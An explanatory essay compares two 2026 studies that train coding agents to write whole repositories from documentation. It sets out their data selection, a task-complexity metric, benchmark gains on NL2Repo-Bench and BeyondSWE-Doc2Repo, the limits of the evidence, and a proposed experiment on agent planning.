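Many training sets for coding agents consist of bug fixes. *DeNovoSWE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead presents 4,818 tasks that require an agent to write a whole repository from its documentation. Language models wrote the documentation from existing projects. It includes the public functions and how to import them, but omits internal details that the tests do not depend on.

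DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted each task at least three times. The researchers kept attempts that passed a minimum share of the tests, which ranged from 90 per cent for the easiest tasks to 60 per cent for the hardest, because a uniformly high minimum would have removed most of the hard tasks. They then trained smaller models to imitate about 11,000 of these attempts.

*From Repositories to Training Environments*, from November 2026, uses a similar approach but has an agent revise the tasks first. The agent tries to maximise *Q* = *A* × *C* × *S*. *A* is 1 if the original program passes every test and an empty workspace earns no credit, and otherwise 0. *S* rises with the amount of code and the number of outside libraries. *C* measures how much the program's functions depend on one another:

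*C* = *R* ÷ *N*²

Here *N* is the number of functions, and *R* is the number of pairs in which the first function can reach the second through a series of calls, counting each function as reaching itself. If a program has 100 functions that never call each other, *C* is 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01. If each can reach 20 functions, including itself, *C* is 0.2. A high value makes the task harder, but it does not indicate good design, since Parnas wanted programmers to limit such dependence.

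The share of NL2Repo-Bench tests that the models passed rose as follows:

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Bug fixes | 4.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeNovoSWE | 4.3% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | DeNovoSWE | 23.5% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | November tasks, not revised | 23.8% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | November tasks, revised | 23.8% | 46.4% |

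On a second benchmark of whole repositories, BeyondSWE-Doc2Repo, DeNovoSWE raised the older Qwen model from 5.8 to 47.2 per cent. Training on bug fixes alone had raised it to 29.2 per cent, more than half of that gain. The older model probably learned a lot about the basics of working as an agent, such as using its tools and running tests. The newer model started at 43.8 per cent and rose only to 50.0.

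The November study provides better evidence that training on whole repositories adds something that other software tasks do not. Its team also trained the newer model on six other sets of software tasks, each with slightly more examples than the whole-repository set and with the same stronger model providing them. None of the six raised the NL2Repo-Bench score above 25.2 per cent. The two studies used different stronger models and harnesses, so the gap between 27.1 and 46.4 per cent does not show which set of tasks is better.

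The effect of interdependence was small. In a separate trial with fewer examples, increasing *C* raised the score from 30.2 to 32.5 per cent, though not steadily, and increasing *S* raised it from 30.2 to 32.9 per cent. Practice on connected programs may help, but these results are weak evidence that it teaches architecture.

Neither study shows that rewarding agents for finished repositories improves their designs. Both trained models to copy successful attempts and did not use reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results on its own attempts. Both also report only test scores, not how well the models organised their code or how easy it would be to change. A badly organised program would have passed the tests used to select the training examples as easily as a well-organised one.

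### The missing comparison

Agents gained most from correct material that someone else had worked out, such as the layout of a finished solution or a tested component. Plans that the models wrote helped less and seem to have needed automatic checks. Compacting the context earlier barely changed the stronger models' scores, so a full context window is unlikely to be the main obstacle when the code on disk preserves most of the progress. Having agents do more work can help, but none of these experiments cleanly separates its effect from that of better planning.

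A better experiment would have one current model build the same large system under four conditions, following either its own plan or one by experienced developers, with or without extra checks. Every agent would receive the same budget and the names that the hidden tests require, so that the developers' plan could not help merely by revealing those names. If the checks removed most of the advantage of the developers' plan, the agents' own plans would be good enough and their main problem would be carrying them out. If a large advantage remained, the agents' designs would be at fault. The researchers would then need to change the requirements and see how easily the same agent could extend each program.
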